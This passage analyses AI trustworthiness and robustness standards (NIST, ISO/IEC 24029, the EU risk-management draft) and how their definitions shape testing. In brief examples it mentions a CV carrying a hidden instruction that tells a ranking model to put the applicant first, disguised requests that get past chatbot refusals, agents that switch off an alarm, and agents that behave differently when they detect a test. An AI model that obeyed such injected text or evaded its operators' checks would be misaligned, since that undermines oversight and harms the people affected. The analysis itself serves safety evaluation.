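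The order of the European work also fits poorly with the idea that committees begin with what is easiest to measure. Accuracy is about the most measurable property on any of the three lists, yet Germany's project for the separate accuracy part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, began only on 4 August 2026, without a draft. The robustness project began the same day. By then the logging draft was already out for comment, and the draft on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), followed three days later. The dates partly reflect the decision to split the old Part 2. Accuracy may also be hard to standardise despite being easy to measure, because no single threshold suits every sector, whereas a committee can require logging without saying how well a system must perform.

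### Safety as one item among several

Presenting trustworthiness as a list encourages people to balance the properties against one another. NIST says that such trade-offs are usual, that not every characteristic applies in every setting, and that some matter more than others. In its fairly mild examples, making a system easier to interpret may conflict with privacy, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. None of the examples sacrifices safety, although the list itself does not rule that out.

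NIST asks organisations to give the most urgent priority, and the most thorough risk management, to dangers of serious injury or death. It also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is incompatible with averaging. If an evaluator scored the seven characteristics from 0 to 4, and a system got 4 on six of them and 0 on safety, the average would be about 3.4, but the score for the weakest characteristic would be 0. A company that advertised the average would be ignoring NIST's text, but it would not break any rule, because the framework is voluntary and users may select the categories they want.

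Raza and colleagues try to prevent this kind of averaging by reporting the eight dimensions separately and setting no default weights. Anyone who needs a combined score for a particular decision must declare the weights before scoring and justify them. Some results also override the normal scoring. An agent that takes unsafe actions in 20% or more of cases gets the lowest band for safety, and one that waits for human confirmation less than 80% of the time can score no higher than 1 out of 4 for oversight.

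These overrides improve on an average, but the 20% threshold is meant to catch systems that are plainly unsafe in ordinary use. Catastrophic failures could be intolerable at a rate thousands of times lower, so a list that puts safety first can still lead to a test that is far too coarse for the worst dangers.

### Why standards writers keep using lists

The main argument for lists is that AI products have little in common. A spam filter that nobody can explain may be acceptable if it works, but a bank that refuses someone a loan should be able to give a reason. For software that controls valves in a chemical plant, safety should come before nearly everything else. A standard that fixed one order of priority would be wrong for most of its users, and writing a separate standard for each product would take decades.

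NIST keeps one general framework and adds "profiles" that adapt it to particular settings. The project's main page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026 for a critical infrastructure profile. JTC 21 started with a similar aim. BSI, the British standards body, described the European project as bringing consistency to high-level requirements across all sectors and stakeholders. StandICT.eu's *Improving the trustworthiness of AI systems with a harmonized standard* presents the project as an entry point to more detailed standards, which would also help clarify who has to meet which requirement.

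This works if somebody does the adapting, which may not happen. *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) warns that high-level principles may stay disconnected from the technical decisions developers make. It cites the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose requirements developers had trouble relating to what they were building. The paper proposes a shared conceptual language that links what each component does to the principles it helps or harms. A recommender system, for instance, might support robustness by behaving consistently but worsen bias by relying too heavily on popular items. The paper presents this language as an aid to assessment and explicitly not as a form of approval.

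The argument for lists seems right for ordinary products. It is weaker for catastrophic risk, because the organisation that builds or deploys the system largely decides the context, and most of the people who would be harmed are not its customers. NIST asks organisations to get input from a broad set of interested parties before deciding to deploy, but a company can skip that step too.

### What researchers mean by trustworthiness

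A review of academic work gives some idea of which items on the list attract attention. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two conferences on AI and society. They found 241 articles that used the word "trustworthiness", discarded six extended abstracts and screened the other 235. They kept 43 in which trustworthiness was part of the contribution and compared these with the dimensions in TS 5723.

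Transparency came up in 21 of the 43 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and controllability in five. Robustness, resilience and security each came up in four, and safety and reliability in three each. These figures fit poorly with the review's complaint that research concentrates on technical attributes such as reliability and robustness.

They also fit poorly with the idea that people study what is easiest to measure. Robustness has many benchmarks, while transparency is hard to quantify. If these researchers had chosen what to study by how easy it is to measure, robustness would probably have ranked above transparency.

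The sample explains much of the result. FAccT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, so the prominence of transparency there is to be expected. Researchers who attack models or measure dangerous capabilities often publish elsewhere, and the search would have missed them if they didn't use the word "trustworthiness", which they may never do. The review counts papers, not money, staff or test runs, so a company could spend most of its evaluation budget on safety without adding a paper to the total. The counts therefore show what one research community associates with the word, but provide very little information about how much testing anyone does.

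Of the 43 papers, 34 did not explicitly provide or adopt any method of verification or validation. Surveys were the most common method among the other nine, appearing in five. Mehrotra and colleagues object that the field confuses trust, a state of mind, with trustworthiness, a property of the system. A questionnaire can show that users feel confident, but verifying trustworthiness in the ISO/IEC sense requires evidence that the system meets users' expectations, which most of these papers don't offer.

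### The revision of the NIST framework

According to its *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST spent 18 months developing version 1.0 of the framework with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. It held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, according to a notice above the online text of NIST (2023). In late 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress and offered version 1.0 for download. NIST has changed other vocabulary faster. It has renamed its AI topic page, now *Super intelligence* (NIST 2017), although at the end of September 2026 the page still listed the framework under its old name. In November, NIST (2026)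 released a draft on attacks against machine learning that uses the term "SI systems" throughout.

The order does not mention the seven characteristics, and NIST could comply by deleting some passages without changing the list. Fairness is the characteristic most vulnerable to cuts, because NIST's discussion of it refers to equality, equity and discrimination, and sorts bias into systemic, computational and human kinds. If the revision cuts this discussion back, organisations that use the framework will have less reason to compare error rates between groups, unless a law or a customer requires it.

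The order is the clearest case so far of a deliberate attempt to change what a definition covers. It put those references at risk for political reasons, not because of measurability; evaluators can measure differences in error rates between groups about as easily as anything on the list. It left the framework's language on serious injury, death and misuse untouched. Any effect on testing will depend on the revised text and on how many companies were testing for fairness because NIST had listed it.

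## Robustness: from a general definition to a pass threshold in ISO/IEC 24029

Among the properties on the trustworthiness lists, robustness is the one where it is easiest to see how a committee gets from a definition to a pass threshold, because the full text of a recent draft is public. SC 42's ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with neural networks, the type of model behind image classifiers, speech recognisers and chatbots. Part 1, published in 2021, surveys methods of assessing robustness and sorts them into statistical methods, which measure a network's performance on data, formal methods, which prove something about the network mathematically, and empirical methods, such as field trials. CEN and CENELEC later adopted Part 1 in Europe as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers formal methods.

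Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, 2025). Voting closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project's status record, but SC 42 could still change the wording.

### From "any circumstances" to a domain of use

SC 42 defines a system as robust if it can keep performing equally well "under any circumstances". No system could literally meet this definition. A speech recogniser, for example, stops working if its microphone is unplugged. The definition began to narrow in Part 1, where it mainly describes circumstances of data input, according to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024).

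Under Part 3, an organisation must define and document the "domain of use" before any assessment. The domain is the range of inputs and conditions the developers designed the system for, which they describe with attributes such as language or lighting. The organisation must also state whether it is assessing robustness to unusual conditions inside that range (in-domain) or to conditions outside it (out-of-domain).

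ISO/IEC illustrates the difference with a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter, a cheap microphone and rare words are in-domain problems. Austrian German is out-of-domain, and so is a change in the proportions of familiar speakers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the recogniser transcribes 97% of men's sentences correctly and 93% of women's. If the share of women speakers rises from half to four-fifths, its overall score falls from 95% to 93.8%, even though it transcribes each speaker as accurately as before.

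The provider defines the system's domain, which affects how much there is to test. A firm that limits its domain to Germany can assess only in-domain robustness and never test the system on Austrian voices. Much deliberate misuse also falls outside the domain, because developers don't design chatbots for people planning attacks. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends in a guide that is not legally binding that providers include reasonably foreseeable misuse when they analyse robustness.

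SC 42 does place one kind of hostile input, adversarial examples, inside the domain. These are ordinary inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network err. To measure robustness to them, testers set a maximum size for the alteration and count the misclassified inputs. This count is informative about attacks such as a doctored road sign, but much less so about someone persuading a chatbot, over a long conversation, to do something it should refuse, because there is no obvious unit for how much the input has changed.

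### Choosing the perturbations and the property

The organisation next lists the "perturbations", or changes in input and conditions, that the system should withstand. A top-down analysis starts from the domain and breaks it into parts, which for a self-driving car might be weather, lighting and road surface. A bottom-up analysis starts from data collected in use, including failures, and identifies kinds of perturbation missing from the list. SC 42 recommends the top-down approach at the beginning of a project and expects bottom-up corrections later. This order is sensible for products that fail often and with little harm, but it offers little protection against a failure that would be catastrophic the first time it happened.

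Perturbations can also occur together. Testers must examine each one separately where possible and then "meaningful combinations". Ten perturbations form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the organisation has to decide which combinations are meaningful.

"Maintaining performance" can still mean several things, and the draft describes four properties that make it more specific:

- **Stability** means that the output stays the same under a given perturbation. A program that sorts customer complaints should put a complaint in the same category after someone adds a typing error.
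- **Sensitivity** concerns outputs that may change, but only within limits. AESIA's example is an insulin pump whose dose must stay within the manufacturer's recommended range.
- **Relevance** concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, and whether that influence is acceptable. A person might discover that a network reads chest scans partly by looking at the hospital's label in the corner. The judgment is subjective and applies to one input at a time, so SC 42 warns against generalising from it.
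- **Reachability** concerns an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment. Testers check whether it can arrive at a particular set of states, which AESIA notes may be goals to achieve or failures to avoid.

AESIA works through an imaginary system that detects false reports to the police. The provider takes equal numbers of true and false reports, changes 5% of the words at random, and checks whether the system still responds uniformly. AESIA calls this a test of sensitivity, but under SC 42's definitions it is closer to a test of stability. An engineer would run much the same test under either name, because the choice of test came from the risk analysis. If a keyword caused the system to dismiss a genuine report, it could do serious harm.

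### Five families of measure

After choosing a property, the organisation needs a way to measure it. The most familiar measure is the **performance drop**. Testers score the system under expected conditions, score it again under unexpected ones, and subtract the second score from the first. For the second test, they might add electrical noise to heart recordings or play a speech recogniser sentences in an unfamiliar accent.

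**Targeted tests** suit perturbations that engineers understand well enough to generate. For example, a tester can add a random web address to the end of each social media post and measure the failure rate, which is how often the system's classification changes. Many of these tests don't need labelled data, because the tester only compares the outputs before and after the change. This saves the work of labelling, but it means the tests don't check whether either output was correct.

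**Separability** measures estimate how small a change could alter the network's decision. Suppose a classifier scores "cat" 0.6 higher than "dog", and each unit of change in the image can shrink that gap by at most 3. Then no change smaller than 0.6/3, or 0.2 units, can switch the decision from "cat" to "dog". In practice, testers have to estimate the 3 from samples, so the 0.2 is also an estimate.

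**Statistical reliability engineering** estimates the probability that the network will violate a robustness property. It is the most promising of the five for rare failures. One technique, multi-level splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For a failure that occurs once in a million cases, testers may be able to define six successive stages, each passed by one in ten of the cases that reach it. The failure probability is the product of the six stage probabilities, or 10⁻⁶, and testers might estimate it from several thousand trials instead of several million. To do this, they need a score that shows how close each case came to failing. For an image classifier, they can use the gap between its scores for the correct label and the runner-up. It is much harder to measure how close an agent came to acting against its operators.

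The same family includes measures of the network's uncertainty, such as entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one answer. A classifier that gives 99% to one of two labels has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and one that splits its probability evenly has 1 bit. SC 42 treats low entropy across predictions as a sign of robustness, but the entropy would still be about 0.08 bits if the label given 99% were wrong.

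Measures of **curvature** describe the geometry of the network's outputs. A network whose outputs form a simpler, flatter shape should react less to changes in the input.

SC 42 recommends using the draft's curvature and separability methods only to compare models, not to assess a single model in absolute terms. But the draft does contain a rule for turning performance drops, targeted tests and reliability estimates into a verdict.

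### Passing a five-point limit

The rule requires an organisation to set a threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the particular use and accepted good practice, and to justify the choice in its documentation. If the measured result is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" for that property.

In an invented example, a speech recogniser transcribes 95% of sentences correctly in normal conditions and 91% in a noisy room. Its provider has set a limit of 5 percentage points on the drop in accuracy. The drop is 4 points, so the system passes.

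The verdict depends on how many sentences the testers use and how the provider expresses the limit. If the testers used a separate set of 1,000 sentences for each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.8 to 6.2 points, so the true drop could easily exceed the limit. With 10,000 sentences in each set, the interval narrows to between 3.3 and 4.7 points. The pass rule compares the measured drop with the limit and includes no margin for sampling error. The same recogniser would fail if the provider had instead capped the relative increase in errors at 50%, because errors rose from 5% to 9%, an increase of 80%.

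Setting the threshold in advance should stop a provider from moving it after seeing the score, but the provider can still change the test. In AESIA's six-step method, a provider sets objectives and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, AESIA's suggested remedies include adding metrics, rethinking the experiments and changing how the provider collects data. Some of these changes may correct a bad test, but a provider that repeats the cycle until the system passes could also end up with a test that is too easy. An auditor would need the records of the failed attempts to tell whether the changes had corrected the test or made it too easy.

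One proposal would limit the provider's freedom with a minimum score. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which turns the AI Act's requirements into automated checks, sets the required level at

τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ),

where τ_baseline is the robustness that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest loss it has declared tolerable, and τ_floor is a minimum for the field, taken from a published benchmark or a future harmonised standard. If the recogniser's provider had claimed 95% and allowed a loss of 5 points, a floor of 92% would raise the pass mark from 90% to 92%, and a score of 91% would fail. The floor makes a real difference, but somebody outside the company has to supply it, and for most uses of AI nobody has.

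### A consistently harmful system also passes

A limit on the drop in accuracy does not exclude a system that was inaccurate to begin with. A recogniser that gets 40% of sentences right in a quiet room and 39% in a noisy one loses only one percentage point, so it would pass the test by a wider margin than the recogniser that scored 95% and 91%.

Harmful behaviour can be equally stable. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses a skin cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as high by telling every user that they don't have it. Such an app would also do perfectly on a stability test, because its answer would never change however blurred the photograph, but it would miss every melanoma. A chatbot that recommends the same dangerous dose of a medicine however the user spells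 the medicine's name is also stable in SC 42's sense.

SC 42 could reasonably reply that it defines robustness separately from performance, which it calls "functional correctness", and that a provider should assess both. This is a good defence of the definition, but a buyer who reads "robust" on a data sheet may still take it to mean "safe".

The definition also leaves open what counts as performance, which helps safety testing. A provider could define performance as the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. If the chatbot refused 99% of plainly worded requests but only 80% of disguised ones, the 19-point drop would exceed a 5-point limit and the chatbot would fail. The definition allows this test but the draft does not require it, so the choice of performance measure matters more here than the definition's wording.

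Even this version of the test would be too lenient for the worst dangers, because it measures an average. If the chatbot refused 98.5% of disguised requests, the drop would be only half a percentage point and the chatbot would easily pass. But someone who made 200 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and for some kinds of help one success is enough. A provider could address this by setting a limit on the chance that any of several hundred attempts succeeds. SC 42's rule for reliability estimates would suit such a limit, because it compares the probability of a violation with a critical level fixed in advance.

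### Reachability and AI agents

Reachability most closely matches the worry that an AI agent will enter a dangerous state, such as controlling a system that its operators told it to leave alone. Testers would name the dangerous states, run the agent many times in a simulated environment, and count how often it reached one. Stability and sensitivity tests treat each input as independent, but in a reachability test each of the agent's actions affects what it sees next.

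SC 42 acknowledges that testers using this method can miss some of the sequences that lead to the dangerous states, because neural networks respond irregularly to their inputs and the environment may too. Testers also cannot easily estimate how likely the missed sequences are. SC 42 therefore recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the space of possible outputs is small enough and testers can run enough sequences to cover it.

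A heating controller with three settings can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, different sequences in ten steps, and a computer can try them all. An agent that chooses among 1,000 commands can produce 10³⁰ sequences in ten steps, and one that writes its own commands as text can produce far more. Part 2 of the series offers formal proofs of reachability, but NIST has conceded that formal verification is not generally achievable for large models. The series therefore includes a suitable property for agents built on large language models, reachability, but no suitable way to measure it in them.

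The committee's terms include dangerous states, and its stated reason for the restriction is technical. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that definitions push dangerous behaviour out of testing. But the effect on a provider may be the same. A company that follows the recommendation will drop the reachability test for its agent and report stability instead, since stability is easy to measure. The recommendation uses "should", so a company may run the agent trials anyway and report how little of the space they covered.

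SC 42 also accepts that a system can achieve robustness through organisational measures, such as handing control to a human operator when it detects unfamiliar conditions. Testers then measure how reliably the system detects those conditions rather than how well it copes with them. This might suit a car that meets fog, but with an agent it works only if the agent or its monitor recognises the trouble in time for a person to act.

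### What NIST, the AI Act and the laboratories mean

The definition in NIST's framework uses "a variety of circumstances" instead of "any circumstances", which is more realistic and less demanding. But NIST adds that a robust system should also limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. The skin cancer app that clears everybody would pass SC 42's stability test but would have trouble meeting that expectation.

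Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and consistent performance throughout a high-risk system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to resilience against "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" and to mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. The Act therefore addresses harm in a way that SC 42's definition does not, but it provides no metric or threshold.

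The Act covers attacks under cybersecurity, in a separate paragraph of Article 15 that names adversarial examples. SC 42 places the same examples under in-domain robustness. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the article's robustness requirement more broadly, to include a system's ability to keep working as intended when people try to get around its safeguards. AI laboratories often use the word similarly, for safeguards that hold up against misuse.

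| Source | What should hold steady | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC draft | Performance on the task | Perturbations inside or outside a declared domain |
| NIST framework | Performance, with limited harm in unexpected settings | A variety of circumstances |
| AI Act, Article 15 | An "appropriate" level throughout the system's life | Errors, faults and inconsistencies, with attacks under cybersecurity |
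| AI laboratories | Safeguards, such as refusals | Deliberate attempts at misuse |

The same model could therefore be robust in SC 42's sense, because it stays accurate despite background noise, but not in the laboratories' sense, because determined users can get around its refusals. An engineer who hears only "we tested robustness" can't tell which test the company ran.

In Europe, the division between robustness and cybersecurity affects which standard contains the test. CEN and CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples, and DIN lists a version from June 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a measure adequately meets a security goal. Robustness has no draft of its own yet. In its December 2025 guide, AESIA told providers to expect prEN 18229-2 to be the main standard for assessing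 robustness, but CEN has since split up prEN 18229-2.

A shortage of experts may be one reason work on robustness is behind work on cybersecurity. An undated notice on StandICT.eu described the search for experts on accuracy and robustness as urgent.

### Who should choose the test

Because the European text is missing, providers have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" robustness means. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a generic standard would change little. It divides the term into "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that should stay steady, and "robustness to what", the perturbations. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model, so a standard that covers every sector cannot supply them and providers have to do so themselves.

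Tamponi and colleagues compare two published studies of networks that detect disease in medical images. The first network detected kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its developers were worried about tampering, so they tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The second detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on images from the United States to see whether it would work on a different population. Both teams measured how well their network distinguished diseased from healthy cases before and after the change. Each team could call its work a robustness assessment, although neither team's test would have found the weakness the other team was looking for.

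A provider with this much freedom can choose a test that its system will pass. Tamponi and colleagues warn of superficial compliance and cite the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, which has a rule against arbitrary choices. In their paper, published a month before the date on the draft of Part 3, they doubted that Part 3 would be specific enough. The draft largely confirms their doubts. The organisation must document the domain, the data and the threshold, and justify many of its choices, but it still makes those choices itself. The draft also covers only neural networks.

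They propose that generic standards set principles and vocabulary, while standards for particular domains list the perturbations that matter there, with their causes and possible countermeasures. The European standards organisations would maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions between official revisions. "Sandboxes", where companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision, would supplement the benchmarks. Under this plan, the developers of the tuberculosis network would find a change of population on the list for chest X-rays, and an auditor could ask why they had left it out of their tests.

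Tamponi and colleagues report that the JRC favours a small number of requirements that apply across sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. One argument for this approach is that fewer documents are easier to write and keep up to date, and CEN and CENELEC have struggled to finish even the generic ones on time. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that more specialised standards would settle the hardest choices. Discussing accuracy, they observe that European standardisation usually avoids hard normative questions, such as how many missed cancers are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms. They expect the standards to regulate procedure and leave those decisions to providers and, eventually, enforcement agencies.

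In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue that a standard should specify what it takes to support a claim of robustness, without prescribing a single test, metric or threshold. An auditor would start from the claim rather than from whichever test is available. The claim would have to specify the system, the behaviour that should remain stable, the conditions and the criterion for success. The auditor's conclusion would apply only to those conditions, and the auditor would have to review it after any significant change to the system. A provider would also have to justify its choice of method and disclose anything the auditor could not examine, such as another company's model inside the product.

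Owotogbe and colleagues derived 43 requirements from 74 studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings indicated agreement. This is weaker support than it looks, because few people will object to statements such as "should document robustness risks, evidence, and conclusions", and even the least popular requirement had 72% agreement. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness. Nobody has yet shown that the requirements improve a real audit.

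Both proposals combine common rules with tests that suit the context. They differ mainly on whether a written justification is enough to constrain a provider. Tamponi and colleagues seem to have the better argument where experts already know what goes wrong, as with X-rays from a new hospital, because a provider can write a plausible justification for leaving out almost anything. Severe misuse of a general-purpose model is a harder case, because it belongs to no single sector and no sector committee is likely to list it. The rule that an auditor must start from the claim may be more useful there, because a company could not then use a 4-point drop in a noisy room as evidence that its safeguards withstand determined misuse.

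## Safety and risk: the European draft standard on risk management

A provider that has to choose its own robustness tests should base them on what could go wrong. In Europe, a separate standard, prEN 18228, will govern how providers work that out. ETUC reported that JTC 21 finished a draft with a revised scope in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The enquiry text dates from May 2026. DIN took comments on its German and English version from 11 September to 11 November, so the wording may still change.

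An older description of the project on StandICT.eu mentions impacts on "individuals, organisations, market and society". The May text covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and JTC 21 says it does not intend the standard for managing risks that organisations themselves face. Article 9 of the AI Act lists the same three, so the law is a better explanation for the narrower scope than a preference for measurable risks. But the narrower scope leaves no obvious place in the analysis for a harm to society that no particular person suffers.

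### Two meanings of risk

JTC 21 and the AI Act both define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. SC 42's guidance on AI risk, ISO/IEC 23894, builds on ISO 31000. NIST's framework combines probability with the size of the consequences, but counts good consequences as well as bad ones.

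Suppose a company sells an AI system that sets the chlorine dose at a city's waterworks and has promised to cut chlorine use by 10%. The two definitions would direct its attention to different events:

| Event | Risk to the supplier's objectives? | Risk under the European draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine use falls by only 2% | Yes | No |
| Chlorine use falls by 15% | Yes, as a favourable deviation | No |
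| A fault wrecks a pump, but a reserve pump keeps the water flowing | Yes, because repairs cost money | Probably not |
| Chlorinated water kills the fish in a river | If the supplier has an environmental objective or could face a fine | Only if people could suffer too |
| An overdose reaches people's taps | If it threatens an objective, such as keeping the contract | Yes |

A supplier that starts from its objectives will measure chlorine consumption, breakdowns and repair costs. If it starts from harm to people, it will feed the system false sensor readings and check whether a dangerous dose gets through. The supplier could run the same test under ISO 31000 if it made "nobody falls ill" one of its objectives, but ISO 31000 lets the organisation choose its objectives, whereas JTC 21 has fixed what the provider must protect.

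The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides, contrasts the two definitions and lists the definition of risk as one way ISO/IEC 23894 does not fit the Act. This is good evidence that a definition can affect what gets tested, but the definition was not the only obstacle. Another problem raised in the slides is that the international documents contain mostly guidance and few requirements. According to JRC, a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. ISO/IEC 23894 would therefore have been unsuitable even if SC 42 had defined risk as the Act does.

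### What counts as harm

JTC 21 adapted its definition of harm from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, usually called Guide 51. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. JTC 21 deleted property and the environment and added interference with fundamental rights. A note brings back damage to property, the environment and critical infrastructure when it can lead to injury, damage to health or interference with rights. In the waterworks, a wrecked pump would count as harm if a hospital could lose its water.

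This edit is hard to reconcile with the idea that committees prefer what they can measure, because JTC 21 removed a harm that is easy to measure and added one that is hard to measure. An insurer can put a price on a wrecked pump fairly easily. Interference with a right is much harder to quantify, and under the draft it need not cause any loss. Reading someone's private data, for example, interferes with their privacy even if they never find out. StandICT.eu notes that many methods exist for setting acceptable levels of risk to health and safety, but that methods are lacking for other risks. JTC 21 made the change because the law it was serving protects people's rights.

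The deletion may matter less than it seems. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property, so a lawyer could argue that destroying someone's house interferes with the owner's rights. Functional safety also has a precedent for counting property damage only indirectly. The *IEC61508 Guide* defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, including injury that results from damage to property or the environment.

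The draft's glossary is not fully consistent, however. It copies the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious harm to property or the environment, but links the word "harm" to a definition from which JTC 21 had removed property and the environment. On a literal reading, a provider might have to treat a poisoned river as a serious incident without having had to consider that risk beforehand.

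### What "safe" means in safety standards

Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. A ladder can therefore be safe even though people sometimes fall off it. ISO/IEC warn that the public tends to hear "safe" as protection from all hazards, when it means protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". They advise committees to avoid the word where possible and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

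The word "recognized" matters for AI because a product can be safe in this sense and still have a danger that nobody has recognised. The word "likely" could also lead a careless reader to leave out hazards that are severe but improbable. The formal definition does not allow that, because severity is one of the two components of risk, and even a small chance of a disaster may be intolerable.

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines *safety* as freedom from unacceptable risk, but notes that the word's meaning can change completely in combinations such as "functional safety". That term comes from IEC 61508, a standard for the electronic systems that keep dangerous machinery under control. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) explains functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. At the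 waterworks, functional safety would depend on equipment such as the valve that shuts off the chlorine.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, covers both AI inside a protective function and conventional protective functions around equipment that an AI controls. In 2025 the IEC circulated a revised vocabulary for IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The revision adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

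NIST's framework takes its wording from TS 5723. An AI system should not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This covers more kinds of damage than the European draft, and it has no qualifier like "tolerable" that would permit a small risk. But it does not specify who defines the conditions. If the waterworks supplier defines them as normal river levels and working sensors, a poisoning during a flood would not count against the system.

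JTC 21 gives "safety" yet another meaning: protection from harm caused by using the AI system. A note to its definition of harm contrasts this with other product safety standards, which understand safety as the absence of unacceptable risk. The change was probably necessary because the Act refers to "risks to safety", and "risks to the absence of unacceptable risk" would make little sense.

### What falls inside the analysis

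The "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documentation, advertisements and sales statements all help to define it. A firm that advertises its software for every kind of waterworks therefore cannot limit the analysis to small rural ones by adding a line to the manual.

The analysis also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Guide 51 defines this as use that the supplier did not intend but that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and gives elderly people, children and people with disabilities as examples of users. JTC 21 uses the AI Act's broader definition, which includes interaction with other systems, and adds a note that misuse can be intentional. According to another note, cyber threats can be hazards. The draft therefore covers deliberate attacks that the provider could reasonably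 foresee.

A provider might sell software that uses a general-purpose language model to rank job applicants. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank it first, which any competent provider should now foresee. Somebody might also use the software to ask how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The provider could reasonably argue that few people would choose recruitment software for that, especially when chatbots are easier to get. Each supplier of narrow software can argue much the same, which leaves the developer of the underlying model to consider this misuse.

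A hazard is any "potential source of harm", which is broad enough to include an agent that switches off an alarm to finish its task sooner. The definition of misuse does not cover a system that acts against its operators during ordinary use, because nobody has used it wrongly. JTC 21's definitions allow the hazard analysis to cover adversarial misuse as well as failures that arise from function, data and interaction, as Bisconti and Galisai recommend.

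The definition of "state of the art" may narrow testing more. The draft tells providers to take the generally acknowledged state of the art into account when they judge whether a system is fit for the market. JTC 21 took the definition from an older ISO/IEC guide and added a note that the term means generally accepted good practice, not necessarily research "still in an experimental stage". Many tests for dangerous behaviour in advanced AI are experimental, so a provider that didn't check whether its agent behaves differently when it detects a test could say such checks are not yet accepted practice.

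This is closer to what the hypothesis predicts than anything in the definition of risk, although the note concerns how mature a method is, not how easily it produces a number. Such a rule is also reasonable, because an unreliable test can falsely reassure people. Providers can still use newer methods, but those that would rather not can cite the note as a reason.

### From a hazard to the risk that remains

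The provider first writes a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. It then identifies hazards and works out how each could hurt someone. At the waterworks, the hazard might be a wrong dosing command. In one risk scenario, a chlorine sensor drifts, the system raises the dose to compensate, and the night operator misses the alarm. The hazardous situation is over-chlorinated water in people's homes, and the harm is the resulting injuries.

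Next the provider estimates the risk. The probability of harm depends partly on how exposed people are and whether they can avoid or limit the harm. Suppose the probability that an overdose leaves the waterworks is 1 in 1,000 per year, one in ten of those overdoses reaches homes, and half of those that reach homes hurt people before a warning goes out. The probability of harm is then 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1 in 20,000 per year. According to a note in the draft, severity need not be a number.

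The provider compares this estimate with its criteria and tests the system. JTC 21 defines testing as activities that help people discover and evaluate a system's properties, a definition it took from the software testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1. This definition is much broader than NIST's and clearly includes open-ended attacks by experts. If SC 42 adopted NIST's wording, the same red-teaming exercise could count as testing in Europe but not under the international standard.

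The Act is narrower than the definition in JTC 21's glossary. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. Open-ended attacks can supplement these tests but cannot replace them, so the legal pressure to use numerical tests comes from the Act rather than from the glossary.

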